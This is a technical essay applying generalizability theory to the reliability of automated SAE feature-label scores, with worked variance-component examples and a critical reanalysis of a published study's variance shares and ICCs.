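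Using models from different companies reduces the risk but does not remove it. The same problem arises with images. Bouanani and colleagues used CLIP to choose contrastive examples and labels, then checked them partly with SigLIP, a similar model. SigLIP also influenced the human rankings of labelling methods described earlier.

Researchers can check the models against a human reference set, a collection of passages on which several people have marked whether a concept is present. The set includes near misses that a model might confuse with the concept. If the scorer says "yes" to 85% of the passages where people see the concept and to 5% of the others, even a perfect label would get a detection score of only about 0.90. Researchers who know these rates can tell whether a low score comes from a weak label or a weak scorer, which they can't learn from agreement between two models.

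*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a partial check of this kind. People rated how well 81 labels described about 700 passages, on a scale from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.32 with a score based on embeddings. With 81 features, the 95% interval for fuzzing runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so the order of the top three is uncertain, though the gap between them and the embedding score is much clearer.

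These ratings show that the better automated scores follow human judgement fairly well. They don't measure how often the scorer is wrong about an individual passage. Measuring that would require people to do the scorer's task on the same passages. Even a few hundred such judgements would help, especially on passages where two labels or two scorers disagree. People also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as a language model.

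## Generalizability theory applied to labels

If four raters judge the same labels on one dataset and agree closely, their scores have a high ICC. Another dataset might still reorder the labels, but the ICC can't show this because, with only one dataset, its effects can't be distinguished from stable differences between units. Generalizability theory splits the variance of the scores into a component for each source of variation, then uses the components to predict how reliable the scores would be with more datasets, more raters or both.

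Generalizability theory comes from educational and psychological testing. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan published an extended treatment in 2001. Cronbach's group started from the observation, quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), that a test score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A school would have accepted another examiner or essay question, and a researcher who scores a label on one dataset with one rater would usually have accepted others too. All the acceptable combinations make up a universe, and a unit's average score over that universe is its universe score. Two researchers who would accept different datasets are therefore estimating different universe scores for the same unit.

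### Seven sources of variation

Suppose a researcher has a set of units, each with one label that stays the same throughout. Every rater marks where each label's concept occurs in every dataset, and the score is the correlation between those marks and the unit's activations. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives a model for students who answer essay questions marked by several raters. With units in place of students and datasets in place of questions, the score of unit $u$ on dataset $d$ by rater $r$ is

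$$X_{udr} = \mu + \nu_u + \nu_d + \nu_r + \nu_{ud} + \nu_{ur} + \nu_{dr} + \nu_{udr}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over everything and each $\nu$ is an effect that averages zero. The effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of the scores is the sum of seven variance components. The values in the table are invented. They add up to 0.100, so 0.001 is 1% of the total.

| Component | What it measures | Invented value |
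|---|---|---|
| Unit | Some labels fit their units better than others, on average over all datasets and raters | 0.030 |
| Dataset | Some datasets give higher scores for all units alike | 0.004 |
| Rater | Some raters' answers give higher scores for all units alike | 0.006 |
| Unit by dataset | A label fits relatively well on one dataset and relatively badly on another | 0.020 |
| Unit by rater | A rater's answers favour some labels over others, for example because the rater counts monkeys as pets | 0.006 |
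| Dataset by rater | A rater does better on some datasets than on others, whatever the label | 0.002 |
| Residual | One rater's reading of one label on one dataset, plus careless mistakes and all other error | 0.032 |

The residual combines the unit-by-dataset-by-rater interaction with random error because each combination of unit, dataset and rater has only one score. Separating them would require repeated ratings of the same combination. If the researcher relabelled the units on every dataset, the unit-by-dataset component would also include changes in the labels.

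### From mean squares to variance components

A G study estimates the components. Suppose the invented one has 100 units, five datasets and four raters, so each unit has 20 scores. The variance of the 100 unit averages is larger than the unit component, because the interactions and the residual don't average out completely over 20 scores. Its expected value is

$$\sigma^2_u + \frac{\sigma^2_{ud}}{5} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ur}}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2_{udr}}{20}$$

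The mean square for units is 20 times the variance of these averages, so its expected value is $20\sigma^2_u + 4\sigma^2_{ud} + 5\sigma^2_{ur} + \sigma^2_{udr}$. To estimate $\sigma^2_u$, the researcher subtracts the mean squares for the two interactions that involve units. This subtracts the residual variance twice, so the researcher adds the residual mean square back once, then divides by 20.

For an interaction such as unit by dataset, the researcher averages over raters and removes the unit and dataset averages from the resulting grid. The mean square measures the remaining variation. The table shows the whole calculation, using mean squares that would give exactly the invented variance components.

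| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.742 | (0.742 − 0.112 − 0.062 + 0.032) / 20 | 0.030 |
| Dataset | 1.912 | (1.912 − 0.112 − 0.232 + 0.032) / 400 | 0.004 |
| Rater | 3.262 | (3.262 − 0.062 − 0.232 + 0.032) / 500 | 0.006 |
| Unit by dataset | 0.112 | (0.112 − 0.032) / 4 | 0.020 |
| Unit by rater | 0.062 | (0.062 − 0.032) / 5 | 0.006 |
| Dataset by rater | 0.232 | (0.232 − 0.032) / 100 | 0.002 |
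| Residual | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The mean squares for datasets and raters are large only because each of those averages covers hundreds of scores.

Variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because the method subtracts mean squares. If the unit-by-rater mean square had been 0.027, the component would have been (0.027 − 0.032)/5, or −0.001. Shavelson and Webb attribute negative estimates to sampling error or a model that doesn't fit the data. Cronbach's group suggested replacing the negative value with zero and using that zero in later calculations. Here that would give a unit component of (0.742 − 0.112)/20 = 0.0315, instead of 0.0318 from the usual formula. The correction introduces a small bias, so a researcher should report the original estimate as well. A value slightly below zero probably means the true component is small, but a strongly negative one is a reason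 to check the model.

Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods can keep variance component estimates from going below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues used restricted maximum likelihood for SAE label scores. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from an American educational measurement council, says that different estimation methods usually give very similar results unless there are negative components.

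### Relative and absolute error

A D study uses the components to predict the reliability of an average over $n_d$ datasets and $n_r$ raters, which need not be the numbers in the G study. The researcher divides each component by the number of conditions that the average covers. Relative error is the error in a unit's standing compared with other units:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{ud}}{n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ur}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{udr}}{n_d n_r}$$

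A difficult dataset lowers every unit's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order and has no place in this formula. It does matter for the size of a score. Absolute error therefore adds the three components that don't involve units:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_d}{n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dr}}{n_d n_r}$$

Each error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, uses relative error, and the dependability index, $\Phi$, uses absolute error:

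$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_u}{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_u}{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The invented components give these results:

| Datasets | Raters | Relative error | Absolute error | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
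| 4 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The generalizability coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between two repetitions of the study with fresh datasets and raters (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). If two researchers each used one dataset and one rater of their own, their scores for the same units would correlate at only about 0.34. If the universe scores of two units differ by 0.2 and the errors are normally distributed, a study with one dataset and one rater would rank the two units correctly 72% of the time, and a study with four of each would do so 94% of the time.

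A researcher who picks the ten best features, or claims that one label fits better than another, needs the generalizability coefficient, provided that all the units were scored on the same datasets by the same raters. If different raters judged different units, a generous rater would raise the scores of only some units, so the rater component would count as error in the ranking too. A researcher who claims that a label scores 0.6, or compares that score with one from another paper that used different data, needs the dependability index.

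Pass marks also depend on absolute scores. For these, Brennan describes a version of the index that includes the distance between the average score $\mu$ and the pass mark $\lambda$:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_u + (\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_u + (\mu-\lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

This index can be high just because the average score is far from the pass mark. If the average score is 0.30 and the pass mark is 0.70, the index for one dataset and one rater is 0.73, while the ordinary dependability index is 0.30. The first index would still be 0.70 if the units didn't differ at all, because nearly all of them would fail every time.

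For a decision about one unit, the probability of a wrong result is more useful. Shavelson and Webb make a similar point about tests that students pass or fail. Suppose a unit's universe score is 0.60 and the pass mark is 0.50. If errors are normally distributed, the unit wrongly fails 35% of the time with one dataset and one rater, and 17% of the time with four of each.

### Spending a fixed budget

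Four datasets with one rater require the same number of ratings per unit as one dataset with four raters, but the coefficient is 0.61 for the first plan and 0.50 for the second. Adding raters to the second plan can't raise its coefficient above 0.030/0.050 = 0.60, because the unit-by-dataset component of 0.020 stays in the error when there is only one dataset.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found such a ceiling in leaderboards for AI agents, where the score depends on the language model, the task and the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools). With the few scaffolds in the data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures concern agents,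 but they support the general advice to add more of whichever condition contributes most to the error.

The best plan also depends on the claim. With 16 ratings per unit, eight datasets and two raters give a generalizability coefficient of 0.80, slightly better than the 0.78 from four datasets and four raters. Both plans have a dependability index of 0.73, because the eight-dataset plan averages over fewer raters and so removes less of the difference in how generously they rate.

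Using language models as scorers adds further facets, such as the wording of the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulates a study in which three language models, each with four versions of a prompt, rate requests written by people learning English. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt agree closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74 when the model and prompt can vary. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Real models may behave differently, but the simulation shows that high agreement between runs can coexist with large differences between models.

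The object of measurement can be a whole SAE instead of a single unit. To compare SAE designs, a researcher would make the SAE the object and treat its features as a random sample. Differences between features then count as error, which averaging over more features reduces. In a study of individual features, the scores should capture those same differences. The choice of object can change the result greatly. Hardy and colleagues found coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

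### Crossed and nested designs

In the invented G study, every rater works on every dataset, so raters and datasets are crossed. If each dataset has its own raters, the raters are nested within datasets. With four datasets and a different rater for each, the relative error is

$$\frac{0.020 + 0.006 + 0.032}{4} = 0.0145$$

and the generalizability coefficient is 0.67. With the same rater on all four datasets it is 0.61, because that rater's preferences for certain labels affect every score. Fresh raters therefore improve reliability at no extra cost in ratings.

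In a nested G study where each rater sees only one dataset, we can't tell whether a rater is generous in general or only on that dataset. Brennan points out that such a study can't be used to predict the reliability of a crossed design, while a crossed study can be used to predict the reliability of both crossed and nested designs. It therefore makes sense to cross the facets in the G study and consider nesting them afterwards.

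Draws are always nested within datasets, since the third draw from Wikipedia has nothing in common with the third draw from a collection of program code. For scores from one rater, the model with draws $s$ is

$$X_{uds} = \mu + \nu_u + \nu_d + \nu_{s:d} + \nu_{ud} + \nu_{us:d}$$

where $s{:}d$ means draws within a dataset. A study with one draw per dataset can't separate the last two effects. Suppose that 0.012 of the invented unit-by-dataset component comes from real differences between datasets and 0.008 from the draw. Four draws from a single dataset would reduce the total from 0.020 to 0.012 + 0.008/4 = 0.014, and no number of draws would bring it below 0.012. Only more datasets could do that.

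This model assumes that all units share each draw. When the researcher instead draws activating examples separately for each feature, there is no common draw effect to estimate. Van der Ben and colleagues used a one-way ICC for draws, which fits this design. A one-way ICC can't detect a choice that raised or lowered all the scores together, such as a shared random seed.

### Fixed and random facets

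So far, datasets and raters have been random facets, meaning that the researcher wants the result to hold for other similar datasets and raters. A facet is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the study. Fixing the dataset moves the unit-by-dataset component from the error to the universe score, because a unit's response to that dataset is then part of what the researcher wants to measure.

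The change can be large. With one dataset and four raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.50 if the dataset is random. If it is fixed, the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.030 + 0.020}{0.030 + 0.020 + 0.0015 + 0.008} = 0.84$$

Both figures are correct and come from the same ratings. The first applies to a claim that the labels fit text in general, and the second to a claim about how well they fit this dataset. A paper that reports 0.84 should therefore name the dataset if it describes its labels as reliable.

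Brennan credits Michael Kane with using this distinction to explain how a more reliable measurement can be less valid. With one dataset and one rater, the fixed-dataset coefficient is 0.57. Only 60% of the variance counted as stable in that coefficient (0.030 out of 0.050) carries over to other datasets. Multiplying 0.57 by 0.60 gives the original general coefficient of 0.34. If the unit-by-dataset component doubled to 0.040, the fixed-dataset coefficient would rise to 0.65, while the general coefficient would fall to 0.28.

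Shavelson and Webb suggest treating the dataset facet as random if the researcher would have been equally willing to use other datasets in place of these. This test, called exchangeability, is more practical than requiring random sampling, since few researchers pick their datasets at random from a list of all datasets. Two collections of general web text may be exchangeable for a claim about web text. A collection of web text and a collection of program code probably aren't, and results from four datasets that differ this much may be better reported separately than treated as a sample. At least one facet has to be random, because if every facet is fixed, the error is zero by definition.

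Scorers can also be treated as random or fixed. In Kishore's simulation, twelve ratings from three models and four prompts have a coefficient of 0.93 if the models are treated as random and 0.98 if fixed. Neither coefficient measures whether the ratings are right. Because Kishore gave all the models the same bias towards longer answers, the analysis counted that bias as a stable difference between answers. Errors that all the scorers share would have the same effect in a study of labels.

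### Why the activation threshold is usually fixed

The activation threshold is hard to treat as a random facet, because values such as 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% are not a sample from any population of thresholds. The size of its variance component would depend on the range that the researcher chose. Suppose a label's score falls by 0.1 every time the active share grows tenfold. Thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5% to 5% would give a variance of about 0.0008, while a range from 0.5% to 50% would give 0.0033, four times as much, for the same unit and label.

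Looser thresholds favour larger concepts, and a variance component hides this pattern because it measures the size of the variation but not its direction. It also makes little sense to treat the threshold as a random facet and average over it, because results at different thresholds describe different things. If a unit's label is "horse" at 0.5% and "brown" at 4%, the first label describes the unit's strong activations and the second describes its activations in general.

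Shavelson and Webb discuss a similar case, in which researchers averaged observations of teachers over reading and mathematics lessons. Teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects, so separate results might have been better. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as fixed. For thresholds, the equivalent is to repeat the G study at each value and report how the average score and coefficients change along the sweep.

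The researcher can then check whether two thresholds rank the units in the same way. Measurement error makes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores too low for this purpose, so the researcher can use multivariate generalizability theory to estimate the correlation between the universe scores instead. In an artificial example from Brennan, which has two criteria in place of two thresholds, the expected correlation is 0.73 between observed scores and 0.87 between universe scores.

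However, if researchers regard every value between 0.4% and 0.6% as equally good, they could reasonably treat thresholds in that range as random. And when the threshold is a quantile of the unit's activations, the quantile is fixed, but its numerical value varies from one draw to the next, and that variation is part of the sampling error.

### Labels as categories

The formulas above apply to scores but not to labels, because labels such as "dog" and "pet" can't be averaged. For labels, the natural quantity is the probability that two conditions give different labels.

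Let $p_{c|d}$ be the probability that a draw from dataset $d$ gives a unit the label $c$, and let $\bar p_c$ be its average over all datasets in the universe. The probability that two draws from the same dataset give different labels is $W$, and for two draws from different datasets it is $B$:

$$W = 1 - \mathrm{E}_d\Big[\sum_c p_{c|d}^2\Big], \qquad B = 1 - \sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}$$

The two are related by

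$$B = W + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_d(p_{c|d})$$

so the difference $B - W$ is the part of the disagreement that comes from changing the dataset. It is zero if every dataset gives the same mix of labels.

The table shows four invented units, with five draws from each of two datasets. The researcher estimates $W$ by comparing the ten pairs of draws within each dataset, and $B$ by comparing the 25 pairs with one draw from each dataset.

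| Unit | Labels on the first dataset | Labels on the second dataset | $W$ | $B$ | $B - W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dog" 5 | "dog" 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | "dog" 3, "pet" 2 | "dog" 3, "pet" 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | "dog" 4, "pet" 1 | "dog" 1, "pet" 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| D | "tent" 5 | "bus" 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Unit B needs larger draws or a decision about whether "dog" and "pet" are different enough to matter. Larger draws wouldn't help unit D, because its label is completely stable within each dataset. The estimate of $B - W$ for unit B is negative because five draws per dataset are too few for a precise result. Estimates of variance components can be negative for the same reason.

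This division is a form of variance analysis. If each label has its own variable, equal to 1 when the unit gets that label and 0 otherwise, the variances of these variables add up to $B$. A researcher can therefore add raters or labellers to the study, calculate each variable's variance components from mean squares, and sum them over the labels.

Agreement can also be high because many units have the same label. If a loose threshold gives most units in a layer the label "brown", two datasets will usually agree whatever they contain. Comparing $B$ with the probability that two different units have different labels corrects for this. For the four units above, that probability is 0.73, so the corrected agreement is $1 - 0.54/0.73$, or 0.26. Brennan describes a general framework for such corrections that includes both Cohen's kappa and the dependability index as special cases.

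For free descriptions, the researcher can replace the yes-or-no comparison with a graded one, such as one minus the Jaccard index between the predictions a scorer makes from each of the two labels.

### Yes-or-no judgements

Raters often answer only whether a label fits. The variance of such answers depends on how common "yes" is: 0.25 if half the answers are "yes" and about 0.05 if 95% are. An ordinary analysis of variance can therefore mistake a change in the average for a change in reliability. A logistic mixed model avoids this by applying the effects to the log-odds of a "yes":

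$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{udr}=1)}{1-P(Y_{udr}=1)} = \beta + \nu_u + \nu_d + \nu_r + \nu_{ud} + \nu_{ur} + \nu_{dr}$$

The model can be read as assuming that each rater has a hidden, continuous impression of how well the label fits and answers "yes" when it is above zero. Its random part follows a logistic distribution, with variance $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Hardy and colleagues use this value as the residual because their data rarely include repeated results for the same combination, and the other formulas stay the same. If the variance components are 2 for unit, 1 for unit by dataset and 0.5 for unit by rater, the generalizability coefficient is 0.29 with one dataset and one rater, and 0.78 with four of each.

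These coefficients describe the hidden scale, which can differ a lot from the percentages readers see. If the unit component is 2 and the average is 50%, units one standard deviation below and above the average get "yes" from 20% and 80% of raters. If the average is 95%, the same difference on the hidden scale gives 82% and 99%. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) defines the components on the observed scores, so they don't depend on how the underlying model is written. Either choice is defensible, but coefficients on the two scales are not comparable.

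### Small samples and similar units

Most studies of labels use few datasets and raters, so their estimates of variance components are imprecise. Shavelson and Webb report simulations in which stable estimates needed at least eight conditions of each facet. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the interaction between answers and models is much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because that estimate uses 120 answers.

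The generalizability coefficient counts only the interactions and the residual as error, so a small study usually estimates it better than the dependability index. But even a hundred units can't make up for an unrepresentative choice of datasets. If one of five datasets is program code and the rest are web text, most of the unit-by-dataset component may come from the code, and the average would then be misleading for another web dataset.

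When SAEs are the object of measurement, the shortage also affects the main variance component. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, notes that the variance between $n$ systems has only $n-1$ degrees of freedom, however many items each system answers. A comparison of three SAE designs therefore has two degrees of freedom, even with thousands of features per design.

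The formulas also use one value of each component for all units, although some units may be much harder to measure than others. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, grouped essays by how predictable their words were and found that the estimated dependability of automated marks fell from 0.88 in the most predictable group to 0.84 in the least. The difference could be larger for units. Suppose the residual of 0.032 is an average of 0.004 for units with common concepts and 0.060 for units with rare ones. With one dataset and one rater, the generalizability coefficient would be 0.50 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. Analyzing the groups separately would reveal this difference if each had enough units.

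A coefficient can be low because the units have similar scores, even when the measurements are good. If a researcher studies only features that already have high scores, the unit component might fall from 0.030 to 0.003 while the errors stay the same. With four datasets and four raters, the generalizability coefficient would drop from 0.78 to 0.26, although the standard error of each score would still be about 0.11. Adding units with deliberately wrong labels would raise the coefficient without making any score more accurate. Brennan therefore advises researchers to report error variances along with coefficients. Here, the standard error is small enough to distinguish a label that scores 0.8 from one that scores 0.3, but too large to rank features whose universe scores typically differ by less than 0.1.

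## Variance decompositions measured so far

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how the scores of SAE labels change with the corpus, the draw, the labelling model, the label's wording and the design of the SAE. They present the results as a variance decomposition, but their calculation is not a full G study, and in their main comparison they compare two different kinds of variance. Their ICCs and rankings are more informative than the decomposition.

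### Five experiments on two language models

The features come from one layer each of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and Apertus-8B, with 65,536. Each experiment aimed for about 250 active features and changed one choice:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or program code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, taken from each feature's 100 strongest.
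- **Labelling model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three rewrites.
- **SAE design:** a standard SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch, or a Matryoshka SAE, which learns smaller sets of features nested inside larger ones.

A new corpus or draw changed both the label and the passages that tested it. In the wording experiment, the passages stayed the same.

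### Agreement between scores for the same feature

The table gives the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

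Rewriting a label hardly changes its simulation or detection score, but simulation and purity scores show almost no agreement from one draw to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative values as rankings less consistent than chance, but shifts that affect all features together can also produce negative values.

The shifts in average simulation score described earlier were nearly the same on both models. The five averages on Apertus were all within 0.07 of those on Pythia, and the purity averages were within 0.03. The two SAEs have no features in common, so the draws themselves must have caused the shifts.

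A one-way ICC counts these shifts as disagreement about individual features. Let $\sigma^2_u$ be the variance from stable differences between features, $\sigma^2_d$ the variance from shifts between draws, and $\sigma^2_e$ the rest. With five draws, the one-way ICC is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_u - \sigma^2_d/5}{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2_e + 4\sigma^2_d/5}$$

which is negative whenever the shifts are large enough. For simulation on Pythia, the published averages and standard deviations give $\sigma^2_d \approx 0.057$ and $\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2_e \approx 0.072$. An ICC of −0.021 then implies that $\sigma^2_u$ is about 0.009. Without the shifts, the ICC would be 0.009/0.072, or about 0.12.

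The same calculation gives about 0.12 for purity on Pythia, and 0.04 or less for both scores on Apertus. These rough estimates change the comparison between scores. If a researcher only needs to rank features, simulation on Pythia is not much worse than detection, which has an ICC of 0.18, though both are poor. Reaching a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 with detection would require averaging about 19 draws on Pythia and 53 on Apertus, from a pool much larger than 100 passages.

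The high ICCs for wording were measured with the passages held fixed, so any luck in which passages a feature got counts as a stable property of that feature. In the wording experiment on Pythia, stable differences between features account for a variance of about 0.085 in simulation scores, but only 0.009, roughly a tenth as much, in the draw experiment. The two experiments chose passages differently, so the ratio is approximate, but most of the variance that looks stable when only the wording changes probably depends on the passages.

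### The ten highest-scoring features

Van der Ben and colleagues report the overlap between lists of top features as a multiple of the overlap expected by chance. The table converts their Pythia results into the approximate number of features that two top-ten lists share. Two lists would share about 0.4 or 0.5 features by chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
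| Corpus | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Draw | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Labelling model | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wording | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

If a researcher picked ten features for closer study by their simulation scores, a new draw would change almost all of them. Even in the better results for corpus and draw, about eight of the ten change.

Fuzzing has the most stable list under new draws. This may be because many features tie, and a program that breaks ties by feature number would put the same ones first every time.

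The paper cites an overlap of 0.68 times chance for simulation scores on both models as part of its evidence for low agreement between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. But its appendix gives 0.68 as the result for all four corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 on Apertus. The evidence about the two web corpora is therefore less clear than the main text suggests.

### Stable averages and similar labels

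An average over many features can be stable even if the individual scores are mostly noise. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws. The scores within a draw have a standard deviation of about 0.055, so an average over 239 features has a standard error of about 0.004. The average would be equally stable if every feature had the same true score and all the differences were random. Researchers therefore can't infer from a stable average whether the best feature on one draw will also do well on the next.

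Similar labels don't reliably indicate stable scores either, because scores also depend on the passages. Labels from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89 on Pythia, compared with 0.85 for labels from the two labelling models. But changing the draw gave much lower ICCs than changing the labelling model for every score except fuzzing.

A feature's labels can also differ across corpora while its scores stay similar. One Apertus feature got labels about headings, physical properties of objects, attributed statements and assembly code on the four corpora. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82, and its detection scores between 0.60 and 0.65. Each label may well describe what the feature does on the corpus it came from, but a researcher who saw only the scores would probably assume that the feature had one stable meaning.

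### The published variance shares

The paper's main text and appendix report different shares of variance. For simulation on Pythia, the draw's share is 59% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. For detection on Apertus, the share for SAE design is 11% in the main text and 15% in the appendix. The table uses the appendix figures, which have 95% intervals.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Labelling model | Wording | SAE design |
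|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | | |
| Simulation | 38% (29–48) | 50% (46–54) | 5% (4–7) | 4% (2–6) | 2% (1–5) |
| Detection | 60% (47–72) | 20% (16–24) | 11% (6–18) | 8% (5–12) | 1% (0–3) |
| Fuzzing | 48% (32–68) | 11% (10–13) | 11% (8–15) | 29% (15–46) | 0% (0–2) |
| Purity | 24% (20–28) | 63% (57–68) | 7% (5–9) | 7% (5–10) | 0% (0–1) |
| **Apertus** | | | | | |
| Simulation | 39% (31–48) | 47% (43–52) | 5% (4–7) | 5% (3–8) | 3% (1–5) |
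| Detection | 46% (37–57) | 17% (15–19) | 9% (7–10) | 13% (8–20) | 15% (9–23) |
| Fuzzing | 29% (17–44) | 8% (8–9) | 6% (5–7) | 57% (38–80) | 0% (0–1) |
| Purity | 23% (20–26) | 62% (56–68) | 9% (7–11) | 5% (4–7) | 1% (1–3) |

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that scoring choices account for more variance than SAE design. At face value, the table overwhelmingly supports this, but there is a problem with the total used to calculate its percentages.

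Every row adds up to about 100%, which leaves no room for differences between features. The feature share can't be close to zero, since the ICC of 0.86 for wording means that features differed a great deal in that experiment. The published shares must therefore leave features out of the total, even though the appendix's formula for total variance includes them. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for half of the variance from the five listed sources, not half of the variance in the scores.

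The model also has no term for interactions or random error. In the G study described earlier, the unit-by-dataset interaction and the residual were the main sources of error in a ranking. Without those terms, this model has to attribute such variance to other sources, and the published figures suggest which ones. For each of the first four sources, the ICC and the standard deviations give a rough estimate of how much one feature's score varies across conditions, including interactions and error. For SAE design, the only available quantity is the variance of the three average scores. The table compares the variance shares calculated from these estimates with the published shares for simulation on Pythia.

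| What changed | Reconstructed variance | Reconstructed share | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.107 | 41% | 38% |
| Draw | 0.121 | 46% | 50% |
| Labelling model | 0.014 | 5% | 5% |
| Wording | 0.014 | 5% | 4% |
| SAE design | 0.006 | 2% | 2% |

The match is close, and for the other three scores on Pythia, the same method comes within about eight percentage points of every published share. So the first four shares probably include all the noise in individual scores, while the share for design includes only differences between averages. Because that noise largely cancels in an average, the comparison understates the importance of design.

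This imbalance is hard to avoid. A feature in one SAE has no designated partner in another, so nobody can calculate how much "the same feature" changes with the design. A fairer comparison would use averages throughout:

| Variance of the average scores on Pythia | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.0036 | 0.00018 |
| Draw | 0.0570 | 0.00004 |
| Labelling model | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
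| Wording | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| SAE design | 0.0059 | 0.00014 |

For simulation, the draw still matters about ten times as much as the design, so comparing average simulation scores from two papers is unwise if their draws vary this much. For detection, the four scoring choices together have only about twice the variance of SAE design. These figures come from two to five conditions each and are very imprecise. They support the paper's conclusion about simulation much better than its general claim.

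On Apertus, the published detection averages are 0.700 for BatchTopK and about 0.62 for the other two designs. That difference is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium to large, although the main text describes all the differences between designs as small.

But this gap may have little to do with design. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus, labeller and scorer, averaged only 0.617 in the experiment on labelling models. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 in that experiment and 0.15 in the design experiment. The number of passages per feature is one possible cause. A feature needed only one activating passage to qualify, and a score based on one or two passages varies much more than one based on ten.

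### Conditions that did not vary together

Van der Ben and colleagues mostly varied corpus, draw, labelling model and wording one at a time, rather than fully crossing them. They estimated the variance components from partly overlapping sets of results, and therefore describe the estimates as approximate. This design cannot show whether GPT-4o mini does relatively better on program code, or whether averaging over draws would help as much on Wikipedia as on the Pile.

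Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so the corpus experiment includes the effect of a new draw. On Pythia, the detection ICC is 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across draws from one corpus, with overlapping intervals. The corpus may therefore add little to the disagreement that a new draw causes. On Apertus, scores agree better across corpora (0.41) than across draws (0.07), which should not happen if the experiments differ only in the corpus. But the corpus experiment used each feature's strongest passages, and only 128 of the 189 Apertus features active in all four corpora had ten activating passages in each.

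A crossed study would be feasible. Four corpora, five draws from each, two labelling models and four wordings make 160 conditions. For the 190 Pythia features active in every corpus, that would take about 137,000 calls to a language model, just under six times as many as all the Pythia experiments used. At the paper's rate of about 1,000 calls an hour, the study would take less than six days.

The detection prompt may have confused Gemini Flash, the scorer in every experiment. The task is to identify which passages show the feature, but the prompt also includes an instruction to answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", which is what the scorer judges in fuzzing. The experiments covered only one layer of each language model, although earlier work had found that later layers were harder to label.

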